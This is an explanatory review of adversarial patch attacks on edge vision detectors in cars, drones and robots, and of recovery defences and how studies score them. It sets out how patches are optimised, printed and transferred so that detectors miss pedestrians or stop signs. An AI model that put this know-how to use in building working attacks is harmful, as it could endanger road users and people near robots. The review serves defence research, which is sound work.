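# Adversarial patches and other physical attacks on edge AI perception, and methods of recovery

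## Edge perception, adversarial patches and what recovery means

An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern that someone places in a scene or image to make a vision model fail. A printed square on a pedestrian's shirt can make a detector miss the pedestrian, and a sticker on a stop sign can make it report a speed limit. Recovery means restoring the output the model would have given on the same scene without the attack. Both matter most on cars, drones and robots, where the model runs on a small computer close to the camera and the machine acts on its output within a fraction of a second.

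### Why the model runs on board

Edge AI means models that run near the sensor, on devices with limited computing power, memory and energy. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, defines edge inference as running a model on such a device, or on a server at the edge of the network, without communicating with the cloud.

Cars run perception on board mainly to avoid delay. The robotaxi company Waymo employs remote staff who answer questions from its vehicles. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds to staff abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels about two metres in 150 milliseconds and about four during a round trip, not counting the time someone spends looking at the picture. The remote staff only give advice, which the car can reject. The Star's *Waymo defends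 use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes the company calling the onboard system the "primary, real-time authority for safe operation".

Jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot altogether. TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025) describes drones that analyse their own camera footage and fly on to the target when this happens. The hardware can be modest. The quadcopter in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* uses a neural network on a 1-gigahertz Arm processor to match the ground below it to stored satellite images. Robots on the ground can also lose their network connection, so Google DeepMind built *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* to run on the robot itself.

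Energy use is also a reason to process data locally. A wireless link uses nanojoules to microjoules for each bit it sends, while one multiply-and-add operation in a modern chip uses picojoules, according to *Performance Analysis of Edge and In-Sensor AI Processors* (Capogrosso, Bonazzi and Magno, 2026). Sending one bit can therefore use as much energy as a thousand to a million operations. The review covers the smallest devices, most of which work under a practical ceiling of about 200 milliwatts. A car has far more power available, but its computer still has to finish each frame before the next few arrive.

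These limits make edge devices harder to protect. *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) points out that protective methods often need more computation than an edge device can spare. The compression that makes a model fit on the device can also undo the protection. For example, adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked examples, loses much of its effect when they round the model's parameters from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers.

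### From camera frame to planner

An object detector turns an image into a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. For a frame of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLOv10 and YOLO26, two members of the widely used "You Only Look Once" family, compute predictions at 8,400 candidate positions on a dense grid, however many objects are in view (*TrackFlood*, 2026). Each candidate has box coordinates and a score between 0 and 1 for every class. The software then drops candidates below a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, a pedestrian whose score falls from 0.85 to 0.35 disappears from the list, even though the network still responds to the person to some degree.

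Several of the surviving boxes usually lie on the same object. The software finds duplicates by computing intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by half its width, share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. The traditional way to remove duplicates, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and sets the score of every other box to zero if its IoU with that box reaches a threshold. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. Chakrabarty (2026), in *YOLO26*, notes that the procedure is sequential, so a crowded scene takes longer. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 avoid it by learning during training to output one box per object. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, outputs a fixed set of 300 predictions and doesn't need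 non-maximum suppression either.

In a typical vehicle or robot, a tracker next links the detected boxes from frame to frame, and a planner uses these tracks, not the image itself, to set path and speed. An object that scores below the detector's threshold is therefore missing from every later step unless an earlier frame or another sensor fills the gap.

The standard score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a detector reports ten boxes in scenes with sixteen pedestrians, and eight of the boxes are on real pedestrians, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. To compute mAP, an evaluator sorts a class's boxes by confidence and computes precision and recall at each step down the list. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision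 (AP) of that class, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes. A box counts as correct only if its IoU with a real object is high enough. According to *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*, the Pascal VOC benchmark uses an IoU threshold of 0.50, while the COCO benchmark averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Because the thresholds differ, mAP scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

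### What an attacker knows, touches and wants

A threat model defines which attackers a defence has to withstand. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker knows part of it, and might know the architecture but not the parameters. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, and white-box attacks useful mainly for testing the worst case. Its white-box category includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker optimises using knowledge of both the defence and the victim model (the perception model under attack).

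Attackers can work around not knowing the model. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sticker attack on face recognition that cut the number of queries from thousands to dozens. Attackers who cannot query the system can develop their pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

Attackers also differ in what they can alter. A physical attack can change the object, by pasting something on a stop sign, or interfere with the camera, by putting a transparent film over the lens. A digital attack changes the pixels after the camera has captured them, which on a real vehicle would require access to its data stream.

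An attacker may want the detector to miss an object (a hiding attack) or report the wrong class (an altering attack). *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also tests appearing attacks, in which the detector mistakes the patch itself for an object.

Much of the early research concerned faint noise spread over the whole image. The attacker may alter every pixel, but each one only by an amount too small for people to notice. Such noise rarely survives the trip through a camera, because the lens, the sensor's processing, the distance, the angle and the light all change the pixels by more than the attack does. With a patch the constraint is the other way round. If m is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

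A(x, p) = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where x is the clean image and p the pattern. Outside the mask nothing changes. Inside it the attacker can use any colour that a printer can reproduce, and typically lets an optimisation program choose the colours that hurt the model most. Denoising and rescaling, which help against faint noise, do less against patches, since nothing limits how strong the pattern is. On the other hand a patch sits in one place, and a defence that finds the place can remove it.

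### Recovery and its neighbours

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, in *Saliuitl*, a paper that also proposes a defence of that name, give recovery a formal definition. Let h be the victim model and h(x) its output on the clean image x. The system receives an input x′, which is either x itself or A(x, p) for some feasible patch p. A recovery method R should return h(x) in both cases, with no indication of which case it faces. The designer picks the method's parameters φ to maximise the expected value of

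log Pr(R_φ(x′) = h(x))

over a collection of inputs in which some carry patches and some do not.

Recovery aims to restore the model's own clean output, which may be wrong. If the detector misses a cyclist in the clean image, a perfect recovery method misses the cyclist too. The definition doesn't require reconstructing the image. Some methods try to repaint what the patch covered and run the model again, while others recover the output directly. Since R receives no information about whether an attack has taken place, damage to clean images counts against it just as a failed repair does.

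Attack detection is a smaller task than recovery. It reports only whether an attack is present, which is enough to warn an operator or discard a frame but doesn't give the planner the pedestrian's location. Hardening changes the victim model itself, usually through adversarial training. *PBCAT* (2025) does this for object detectors, against both patches and adversarial textures. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the output on a given image.

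Recovery overlaps with other kinds of defence. Saliuitl first checks for an attack and repairs only the images it flags, and some certified defences are also recovery methods. The formal definition even covers hardened models, because φ may include the parameters of h. However, "recovery" usually refers to methods that leave the victim model unchanged and add a step around it. The manufacturer then does not have to retrain the model, but the device has to run the added step during operation.

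### How studies score a defence

The recovery rate and the lost prediction rate together best describe a recovery method. The recovery rate is the share of images on which an attack succeeded whose correct output the defence restores. The lost prediction rate is the share of clean images on which applying the defence makes the output wrong. Suppose a patch causes a failure on 100 images, and a tester runs a defence on those images and their clean originals. If the defence restores the correct output on 60 of the attacked images and makes it wrong on 3 of the clean ones, its recovery rate is 60% and its lost prediction rate is 3%.

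Attacks are rare, which makes this a poor trade. A camera at 30 frames per second produces a million frames in a little over nine hours. If 100 of them contain an effective patch, and the same rates hold on the road, the defence recovers the correct output on 60 frames but loses it on about 30,000. Byrd Victorica and colleagues therefore treat a low lost prediction rate as extremely important in realistic use. They add a third measure, the inflicted attack rate, which is how often the defence makes the output wrong on images where the patch alone had failed to do so.

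The paper counts an attack on a detector as effective if at least one object in the clean output has an IoU below 0.5 with every box in the attacked output. This rule captures hiding attacks but, taken literally, would miss an altering attack that leaves the box in place and changes only the label. The recovery rate also doesn't penalise a defence for inventing objects, so one that floods the frame with false boxes can still score well. mAP does penalise false boxes, so the paper also reports a normalised version, which is the mAP with the defence running divided by the mAP on the clean images without it. The paper treats the victim model's clean output as the truth throughout, which fits its definition of recovery, but the scores therefore don't measure accuracy against human labels.

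Sample sizes can also be smaller than they look. The supplement to *Saliuitl* (2025) reports that a single patch succeeded on 22.92% of the 288 test images from INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs. The recovery rate is therefore measured on 66 images, and the lost prediction rate on their clean originals. A defence that spoiled none of those clean images could still have a true lost prediction rate of about 4%.

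Other studies report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack has its intended effect, though each study defines that effect differently. Some measure how accurately a defence locates the patch, using the IoU between the region it marks and the real one. Zheng and colleagues found this to be a poor guide to how well a defence stops attacks. In their comparison, NAPGuard located patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches.

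### Kinds of evidence

Most results come from digital experiments, in which researchers paste a patch into stored images. Because they have the clean originals, they can compute h(x) exactly and repeat the test thousands of times. However, they never print the patch or photograph it, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work in the physical world.

A test with printed patches includes those steps. Zheng and colleagues used a phone to take 540 frames of 30 kinds of printed patch at several distances, angles and light levels, and found that the attacks weakened with distance. Such tests are small, and they can't compare the same photograph with and without the patch. Testing a commercial product can also show whether an attack gets past the tracker, the planner and any other sensors, but the testers often don't know which model is inside, and a software update may change the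 result.

Benchmarks test many defences under the same conditions, so they rank them fairly against the attacks they include. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues has 94,000 images but only 94 kinds of patch, so its size can give a misleading impression of its coverage, and a defence may face a kind of patch that the benchmark lacks. A proof of robustness covers even patches that nobody has made yet, provided they stay within its assumptions about size and number. Such proofs are the exception, and NIST observes that most countermeasures in machine learning are justified by having worked in practice.

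Hardware measurements record the time, memory and energy that a defence uses on a particular device. Byrd Victorica and colleagues timed several defences on a machine with Intel Xeon processors and an NVIDIA T4 graphics card. Their timings show how the defences compare in speed on that machine, but not what frame rate they would reach on a drone with a 1-gigahertz processor.

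## Digital experiments: how patches are made and what they do to detectors

Researchers design most adversarial patches on a computer. An optimisation program starts with a random pattern, pastes it into stored photographs, measures how the model responds, and adjusts the pattern until the model fails as often as possible. These experiments show that a small square of pixels can disable a good detector. Their results are easy to misread, because any square pasted over a car hides part of it, and this alone may cause the detector to miss the car even if the square's colours were not optimised.

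### The patch formula and expectation over transformation

The formula (1 − m) · x + m · p describes a patch at one size, angle and position. In front of a moving camera all of these change. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, therefore defined an operator A(p, x, l, t), which applies a transformation t (a rotation, for example) to the pattern p and pastes the result at location l in the scene x. In the mask notation of *Jujutsu* (2021), a paper about defending classifiers, the patched image is

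A(p, x, l, t) = (1 − m) · x + m · t(p)

where the mask m is 1 wherever the transformed patch lands. The attacker then looks for the pattern that works best on average:

p̂ = arg max_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the class the attacker wants the model to output. X is a collection of scenes, and T and L are the ranges from which the program randomly draws transformations and locations. E is the average over these draws. In each round the program pastes the current pattern into a batch of scenes, computes which change to each of the pattern's pixels would raise the average, and adjusts the pixels slightly in that direction. The model's parameters stay fixed.

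Expectation over transformation is a method that optimises a pattern for its average performance across many sizes, angles and light levels. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) explains that the older approach searched for a single altered image close to the original, without allowing for changes in how a pattern looks in the real world. A program that optimises for one exact image can exploit coincidences, such as the way the edge of a stripe falls on the pixel grid, that disappear when the camera moves back a step or a cloud covers the sun. Patterns that depend on such coincidences score badly when averaged over many conditions, so the program keeps only features that survive the changes.

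The logarithm strengthens this effect. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 in half the views and 0.01 in the other half, while a second pattern gives it 0.5 in every view. Both have an average probability of 0.5, but the average logarithm is about −2.3 for the first and −0.7 for the second, so the program selects the second pattern, which works moderately well in every view.

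Averaging helps only with the changes the program samples. Rotating and resizing a flat square doesn't prepare it for the folds in a T-shirt. Wei and colleagues cite an attack in which modelling how cloth deforms raised the success rate from 48% to 74% against YOLOv2, and from 34% to 61% against Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. They also note that many papers apply several transformations together, which leaves unclear how much each contributes.

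Brown and colleagues used the objective to make a sticker that image classifiers labelled as a toaster. The classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the team put the printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests on 400 images at each patch size, a picture of a real toaster did much worse than the optimised pattern, so resemblance to a toaster can't explain the effect. A patch that works in any scene has to be fairly large, whereas other researchers had fooled a classifier on a single known image by changing one pixel out of 1,024.

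### Smooth patterns and printable colours

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, adapted the method to hide people from YOLOv2. They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the pattern onto each person it found, and had the program minimise

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

The last term, L_obj, is the highest objectness score in the image. Objectness is YOLOv2's estimate of the probability that a candidate box contains an object of any kind. The team set the weights of the other two terms, α and β, by trial and error.

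L_tv measures how much neighbouring pixels of the pattern differ:

L_tv = Σ_{i,j} √[ (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² ]

Total variation is low for smooth areas of colour and high for speckle. From a distance, a camera merges many small dots of ink into one pixel, so fine speckle blurs into a dull average colour while broad shapes remain visible.

L_nps is the non-printability score. For every pixel of the pattern it takes the distance to the nearest colour in a set C that a printer can reproduce, and adds these distances up:

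L_nps = Σ_{p_patch ∈ p} min_{c ∈ C} |p_patch − c|

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.95 and the nearest printable value is 0.80, it adds 0.15 to the score. Without this term, the program may rely on vivid screen colours that the printer will change.

However, a set of printable colours is specific to one printer. In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas dropped the printability score and randomly distorted the patch's colours during optimisation, so that the optimisation averaged over printing variation along with the other transformations.

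Thys and colleagues also tried minimising the score of the class "person". One resulting pattern looked like a teddy bear, and the detector reported a teddy bear. Minimising objectness worked better. With the detection threshold at 0.4, YOLOv2 found only 26% of the people who carried the optimised patch, compared with 87% when the patch contained random noise. This indicates that covering part of the body had little effect by itself in these fairly large, full-body images.

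### Naturalistic patches

Patterns made pixel by pixel usually look like abstract, garish blotches, and a guard or a passer-by may notice them. To get a more ordinary-looking pattern, an attacker can use an image generator, typically a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN's generator G turns a short list of numbers z into a picture that resembles its training photographs. The attacker sets p = G(z) and lets the program adjust z in place of the pixels:

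ẑ = arg min_z E_{x, t, l} [ L_obj(A(G(z), x, l, t)) ]

The result might be a picture of a dog that lowers the detector's scores and would pass as a print on a shirt. Wei and colleagues list clothing patterns of this type that another team produced with BigGAN. The natural look leaves the attacker fewer patterns to choose from, because the generator G can only produce pictures similar to those it learned from. This makes it harder to find a pattern that also withstands many transformations.

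Another way to disguise a patch is to start from a chosen picture and let no pixel change by more than a fixed amount ε. Brown and colleagues described this constraint, and they used a related method to disguise their toaster patch as a tie-dye peace sign, which kept much of the patch's effect. Both kinds of disguise matter for recovery, because a defence trained to detect noisy textures may miss a patch that looks like a normal photograph.

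### Why a small region can dominate the output

Brown and colleagues attributed their result to how classifiers are trained. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to find the most salient item. An optimised patch can be far more salient to the network than any real object. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a paper on a defence against multiple patches, similarly argues that networks give too much weight to salient local features.

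A patch can outweigh the rest of an image even when it covers a minority of the pixels, as a simple example shows. Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If a unit has 400 inputs, each contributing +1 or −1, the signs in an ordinary scene are mixed and largely cancel, leaving a total of around 20, positive or negative. A patch that controls 40 of those inputs and makes each one contribute +1 adds 40, which nearly always outweighs the other 360. Real networks are more complicated, but the optimisation works in a similar way. It finds colours whose effects add up, whereas those of a natural texture would do so only by chance.

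The strong response then spreads through the later layers. In a convolutional network, each first-layer unit responds to a few neighbouring pixels, and each later layer combines the outputs of neighbouring units, so units in later layers depend on larger parts of the image. YOLOv2's output grid is 32 times coarser than the image in each direction. Each cell depends on a wide area of the image, so a patch on someone's chest affects all the cells that could report that person. In a transformer, attention lets each region use information from every other region directly.

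To hide an object, the patch only has to push a few objectness scores below the detection threshold. Each cell of YOLOv2's grid produces five candidate boxes, each with its own score, and most of these scores are already low for a given person. The person's head and legs still produce their usual responses in the early layers, but the patch's contribution outweighs them in later layers.

Brown and colleagues made their toaster sticker to fool a classifier, and expected a detector to report it as a toaster and still find everything else in the picture. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports results that fit that expectation. Patches optimised for classifiers lowered the mAP of YOLOv8 only from 36.69 to 33.41, and that of Faster R-CNN from 36.88 to 33.62. Adding natural image noise lowered the scores to 15.87 and 20.89, which the paper treats as a successful transfer of the combined attack.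 However, the comparison includes no score for noise alone, so the noise by itself may have caused most of the extra loss.

### GuardAI's aerial patch study

Drones photograph cars and people from above and far away, so each object covers few pixels. GuardAI, the EU-funded project that Savva and colleagues describe, tested patches on such images, and *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) gives the results. The project ran a YOLOv5 detector on VisDrone, a set of drone photographs from 14 Chinese cities, and used the labelled boxes to paste patches onto the objects. It kept the detector frozen, so any change in the scores came from the patches.

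| Patch | Size and placement | Average precision | Average recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.993 | 0.996 | – |
| Random pixels | 64×64, random position, rotated | 0.178 | 0.278 | 0.472 |
| Plain grey | 64×64, random position, rotated | 0.165 | 0.254 | 0.577 |
| Plain white | 32×32, fixed position, not rotated | 0.356 | 0.414 | 0.303 |
| Checkerboard | 32×32, fixed position, not rotated | 0.343 | 0.397 | 0.434 |

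Pikoulis and colleagues conclude that successful attacks don't necessarily require sophisticated textures, which makes the attacker's job easier. Their table can't show whether patch colour matters much, because the grey and random patches were larger than the white and checkerboard ones and were placed and rotated differently. Only comparisons within each pair are fair, and in those, average precision differs by no more than 0.013.

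The success rates are harder to interpret because the report doesn't define success for this experiment. With random patches, average recall fell by 72 percentage points, yet the success rate was 47%. Perhaps the success rate counted only objects the detector missed entirely, while recall also fell when the detector found an object but drew the box badly.

### Occlusion as an alternative explanation

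None of the four patterns is optimised. A plain grey square contains no adversarial pattern, and the simplest explanation for its effect is that it covered the objects. YOLOv5 may also treat grey as empty space. Shrestha and colleagues, who also used YOLOv5 on VisDrone, filled the margins of their images with grey pixels, and training on such images exposes a detector to many grey areas that never contain an object.

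The sizes of the objects support this explanation. *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) reports that 68% of VisDrone objects cover fewer than 32×32 pixels. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports 54%, with 22% below 16×16. The two papers also give different object totals, so they probably counted different parts of the dataset. By either figure, a 64×64 patch has more than four times the area of most objects and would usually cover them completely. This assumes that the project pasted the patches at their nominal size, but Pikoulis and colleagues mention that some configurations scaled the patch to the object.

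HEART's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks*, a guide for people who test detectors, warns that an object behind a patch disappears from the results whether or not the patch is effective. The remedy is an occlusion control, in which the tester pastes an optimised patch and a meaningless one of the same size at the same place, and attributes only the difference between their effects to the optimised pattern. GuardAI's study has the meaningless patches but no optimised patch to compare them with.

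Shrestha and colleagues compared optimised patches with random noise. They removed objects smaller than 0.05% of the image (about 14×14 pixels in a 640×640 frame) and limited the patch to 30% of each object's box. Across four versions of YOLOv5, random noise lowered mAP by 37% on average and optimised patches lowered it by 80%. Covering part of the object therefore accounts for much of the damage, but optimisation roughly doubles it.

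The share of the harm caused by noise alone varies a lot between classes. For the smaller YOLOv5 model pretrained on COCO, average precision on people was 0.68 without a patch, 0.53 with a random-noise patch and 0.03 with the optimised patch. On trucks it was 0.46, 0.14 and 0.03, so noise alone caused most of the drop. Random noise doesn't isolate the effect of occlusion, because it also adds a busy texture that a grey square would not.

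*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* describes optimised patches that are placed outside aerial targets and still hide them from detectors. Occlusion can't explain this effect, so optimised patches are a real threat to aerial detectors. The detector in GuardAI's results shows a different weakness, because it loses small objects when something covers them.

Recovery depends on how much of the car is covered. If a patch covers 30% of it, a defence can remove the patch and the detector may recognise the car from the rest. If a grey square covers the whole car, removing the square leaves nothing to recognise, and the defence would have to guess from the surroundings that a car was there.

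### The near-perfect clean score

The clean average precision of 0.993 is far above what detectors normally achieve on such images. *Enhanced Small Target Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion and Attention Mechanisms* (2025) reports an mAP of 0.337 for YOLOv5 on VisDrone at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 0.395 with an added attention module. Shrestha and colleagues got between 0.64 and 0.71, but only after removing the tiniest objects and reducing the task to four classes. Savva and colleagues report 39.87% for YOLOv10 in GuardAI's test on another set of drone images.

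Pikoulis and colleagues don't explain how they got the score or which part of VisDrone they used. They may have used the detector's own output on the clean images as the reference. Thys and colleagues did this, which gave them a perfect clean score, and HEART's guide does it with VisDrone images. Different confidence thresholds for the reference and the test could explain why the drone project's score is slightly below 1. The images may also have come from the detector's training set or from a small selection of easy scenes.

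If the reference labels came from the detector itself, the scores measure how much the patches changed its output, not how accurately it finds real objects. The test would also leave out the many tiny objects that YOLOv5 misses in clean images, so the size statistics for VisDrone would overstate how many of the tested objects a patch could cover completely. If the images came from the training set, the clean score and the drop might both be different in new scenes. Publishing the list of images and the source of the labels would resolve both questions.

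### What digital tests control and what they leave out

A digital test can hold everything constant except the patch. *PADetBench* (2024) does this in three-dimensional scenes, using the driving simulator CARLA to test 20 physical attack methods under the same weather, viewing angles and distances. It also includes clean objects and objects covered in random noise for comparison.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, identify two steps that separate a digital pattern from a physical one. Someone has to manufacture the pattern, and a camera has to capture it again. They write the image that finally reaches the model as

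x_adv = x + R(M(δ), c)

where δ is the digital pattern, M the manufacturing step, R the capture by the camera, and c the conditions at that moment, such as weather and distance. A typical digital test leaves out both M and R. A low-resolution printer loses detail that the attack may need, rough paper takes ink less well than smooth paper, and a poorer camera sensor loses more of what remains. Random changes in brightness and noise imitate some of these losses, but printed patches often still lose part of their effect.

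Patch placement is also often unrealistic. According to *REAP* (2023), a benchmark aimed at more realistic conditions, earlier simulations often assumed that the attacker could put a square patch, aligned with the image axes, anywhere in the picture. GuardAI's study took positions from the labelled boxes, giving the attacker an accuracy that is hard to match on a moving vehicle. Thys and colleagues noticed that their attack mostly failed when the patch was away from the centre of the person, because they had optimised it only for the centre.

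### Transfer between detectors

A patch made on a substitute model is a threat only if it also works on the target, and within a family of models it usually does. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a patch to hide cars from the small YOLOv5 model, and it hid 78.1% of the cars the model had previously detected. The same patch hid 75.7% on a model with the same architecture but separately trained parameters, and 69.0% and 79.0% on two versions of the large YOLOv5 model. Developers often retrain a standard YOLO model on their own data, and these results suggest that the retraining offers little protection.

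Transfer to a different kind of detector is less reliable. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of roadside pedestrian detectors, reports success rates for patches moved between three YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based D-DETR. A patch made for YOLOv5 succeeded 87.05% of the time on YOLOv2. Patches made for YOLO models succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time on Faster R-CNN, and 16.19% to 61.90% on D-DETR. Patches made for D-DETR succeeded 74.10% to 74.67% of the time on YOLO models. An attacker without access to the target would therefore do better to optimise on the transformer, at least with this method. The paper attributes the pattern to differences in detection heads and training objectives, which is plausible but would need a separate experiment to confirm.

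The low success rates on Faster R-CNN suggest that the patches in this test did not hide people from other detectors just by covering part of them. A patch covers the same part of a person whichever detector is used, so if covering were enough, the patches would have succeeded on Faster R-CNN more than 3.81% of the time, unless that detector handles partly hidden people much better than the others do.

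*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports, more worryingly, that patches made with its TriPatch method transferred well in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, on both INRIA and COCO. Thys and colleagues had found in 2019 that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. The three papers used different attacks, so a low transfer rate may reflect the limits of the attack rather than the safety of the detector. In aerial images, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* reports drops in average precision of up to 87.86% on known models and 85.48% on unknown ones. These are the attacker's best cases, but they suggest that keeping the model secret offers little protection.

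Where the attacker optimises the patch may also matter. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares patches optimised and tested digitally with patches optimised and tested on real objects. An attack aimed at Faster R-CNN lowered confidence across detectors by an average of 39.1% in the digital version and 52.4% in the physical one. Both the optimisation and the test changed, so it isn't clear which made the difference. On a potted plant, the physical patch lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence by 41.6% and YOLOv11's by 100%, even though it wasn't optimised for YOLOv11. YOLOv11 may just be worse at recognising a partly covered plant, and checking this would require a test with a meaningless patch of the same size.

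## Tests with printed patches, from the laboratory to commercial cars

A printed patch loses some detail and colour before it reaches the detector, and on a moving vehicle the detector has many frames in which to find the object. Both weaken most attacks, but a few printed patterns have defeated commercial products in most or all attempts.

### What printing and photographing do to a patch

The effect of distance is easy to calculate. An object of width L at distance D covers

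s = f · L / D

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, a patch 20 cm wide covers 40 pixels at 5 metres, 10 pixels at 20 metres and 5 pixels at 40 metres. By then little of the pattern's structure is left. An oblique view squeezes the patch as well. At 60 degrees from straight on, it appears half as wide.

Lighting changes the colours because a camera records the light that the ink reflects. Red ink reflects little blue light, so under a blue lamp it looks almost black, and the contrast between red and other dark areas disappears. In very bright light the pixels reach their maximum value, so pale colours all become the same white.

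Motion blur depends on speed and exposure time. For a car at 50 km/h, a sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side moves across the image at about 400 pixels per second. A 10-millisecond exposure blurs the sign by four pixels, and a 20 cm patch at that distance is only 20 pixels wide. Exposures are longer at night, which increases the blur. The camera's software also smooths out noise and adjusts exposure and white balance to suit the whole scene, so the same patch can look different against a different background.

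Attackers prepare for these changes by simulating them while optimising the pattern, a method called expectation over transformation. They also use stronger patterns. According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), physical attacks typically need much larger changes to the image than digital ones.

### An indoor scene under coloured light

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, compared a printed patch with digital copies of it in one indoor scene containing a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. The patch's designers had optimised it to suppress all of YOLOv3's detections, wherever the patch appeared in the picture. The team printed it on ordinary paper, usually at a quarter of the image's width, and changed one condition at a time. They measured mAP, so a low score means a successful attack.

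Geometric changes affected the printed and digital patches similarly. The patch still worked when tilted up to 40 degrees around two axes but failed beyond 20 degrees around the third. Larger patches worked better, and the digital copy was somewhat more effective throughout. The digital copy stopped hiding the tennis racket once the patch's edge was about 400 pixels away, so it did not work from every position in the picture.

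Colour produced a much larger gap. The team lit the scene with a coloured lamp and trained a small neural network to find the digital colour change that best matched the lamp's effect. In the example they highlight, YOLOv3 scored an mAP of 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 on the digital imitation, so the patch worked only in the imitation. The difference, about 64% of the higher score, is the study's best-known figure. It compares two scores under one colour of light, so it doesn't mean that printed patches generally lose 64% of their strength.

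Bright light also defeated the printed patch. The team fixed the camera's exposure to overexpose the image, and once the pixels reached their maximum value, the detector scored as well as it did without a patch. The digital copy worked at every brightness. Dimming the light had little effect on either version. A camera with automatic exposure would avoid some of this overexposure, so bright light would weaken the patch less in normal use than it did in this test.

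Schack and colleagues tested blur only with a digital filter. When the filter removed enough detail, the detector did about equally well with and without the patch. They list outdoor light, weather and movement among the factors they left out. Their results are more useful as evidence that digital colour changes are a poor substitute for real light than as an estimate of what happens on a road.

### A stop sign in front of a small research car

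D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested printed patches on a complete edge system in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*. They used a Quanser QCar, a small research car that ran the compact YOLOv5n detector on an NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer. They trained the detector on traffic signs pasted into backgrounds from the car's own camera, with its lens distortion. They optimised the patches on a larger YOLOv5 model trained on the same images, which gave the attacker unusually good knowledge of the target.

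The patches came from an image generator that started from a peacock, a dog or a bear. The team also printed plain white and black squares as occlusion controls. They tested three sizes at three positions on the sign and five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 metres. At the shortest distance, the small, medium and large patches covered about 6%, 11% and 14% of the image. The car and sign stood still while the detector ran for 15 seconds, and the team calculated the detector's average confidence in the class "stop sign".

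The table gives the change in confidence, averaged over the three optimised patterns and over the two plain squares.

| Distance | Confidence without patch | Small: optimised / plain | Medium: optimised / plain | Large: optimised / plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.18 / +0.01 | −0.30 / −0.20 | −0.35 / −0.25 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.01 / +0.01 | −0.16 / −0.07 | −0.30 / −0.25 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | 0.00 / −0.01 | −0.03 / −0.03 | −0.11 / −0.11 |
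| 0.60 m | 0.79 | +0.02 / 0.00 | 0.00 / −0.05 | −0.08 / −0.10 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.01 / −0.02 | −0.01 / −0.02 | −0.01 / −0.05 |

The small patches at 0.30 metres are the best evidence of a real adversarial effect, because plain squares of the same size had no effect. With large patches, covering the sign explains most of the drop in confidence, and from 0.45 metres onward the plain squares did as well as the optimised patterns or slightly better. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, since confidence without any patch varied between 0.71 and 0.90 with no clear trend.

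The largest drop, 0.36, left an average confidence of 0.42, so a detector with a threshold of 0.4 would usually still report the sign. The team recorded only confidence, so the results don't show how often the sign disappeared or whether the car would have braked.

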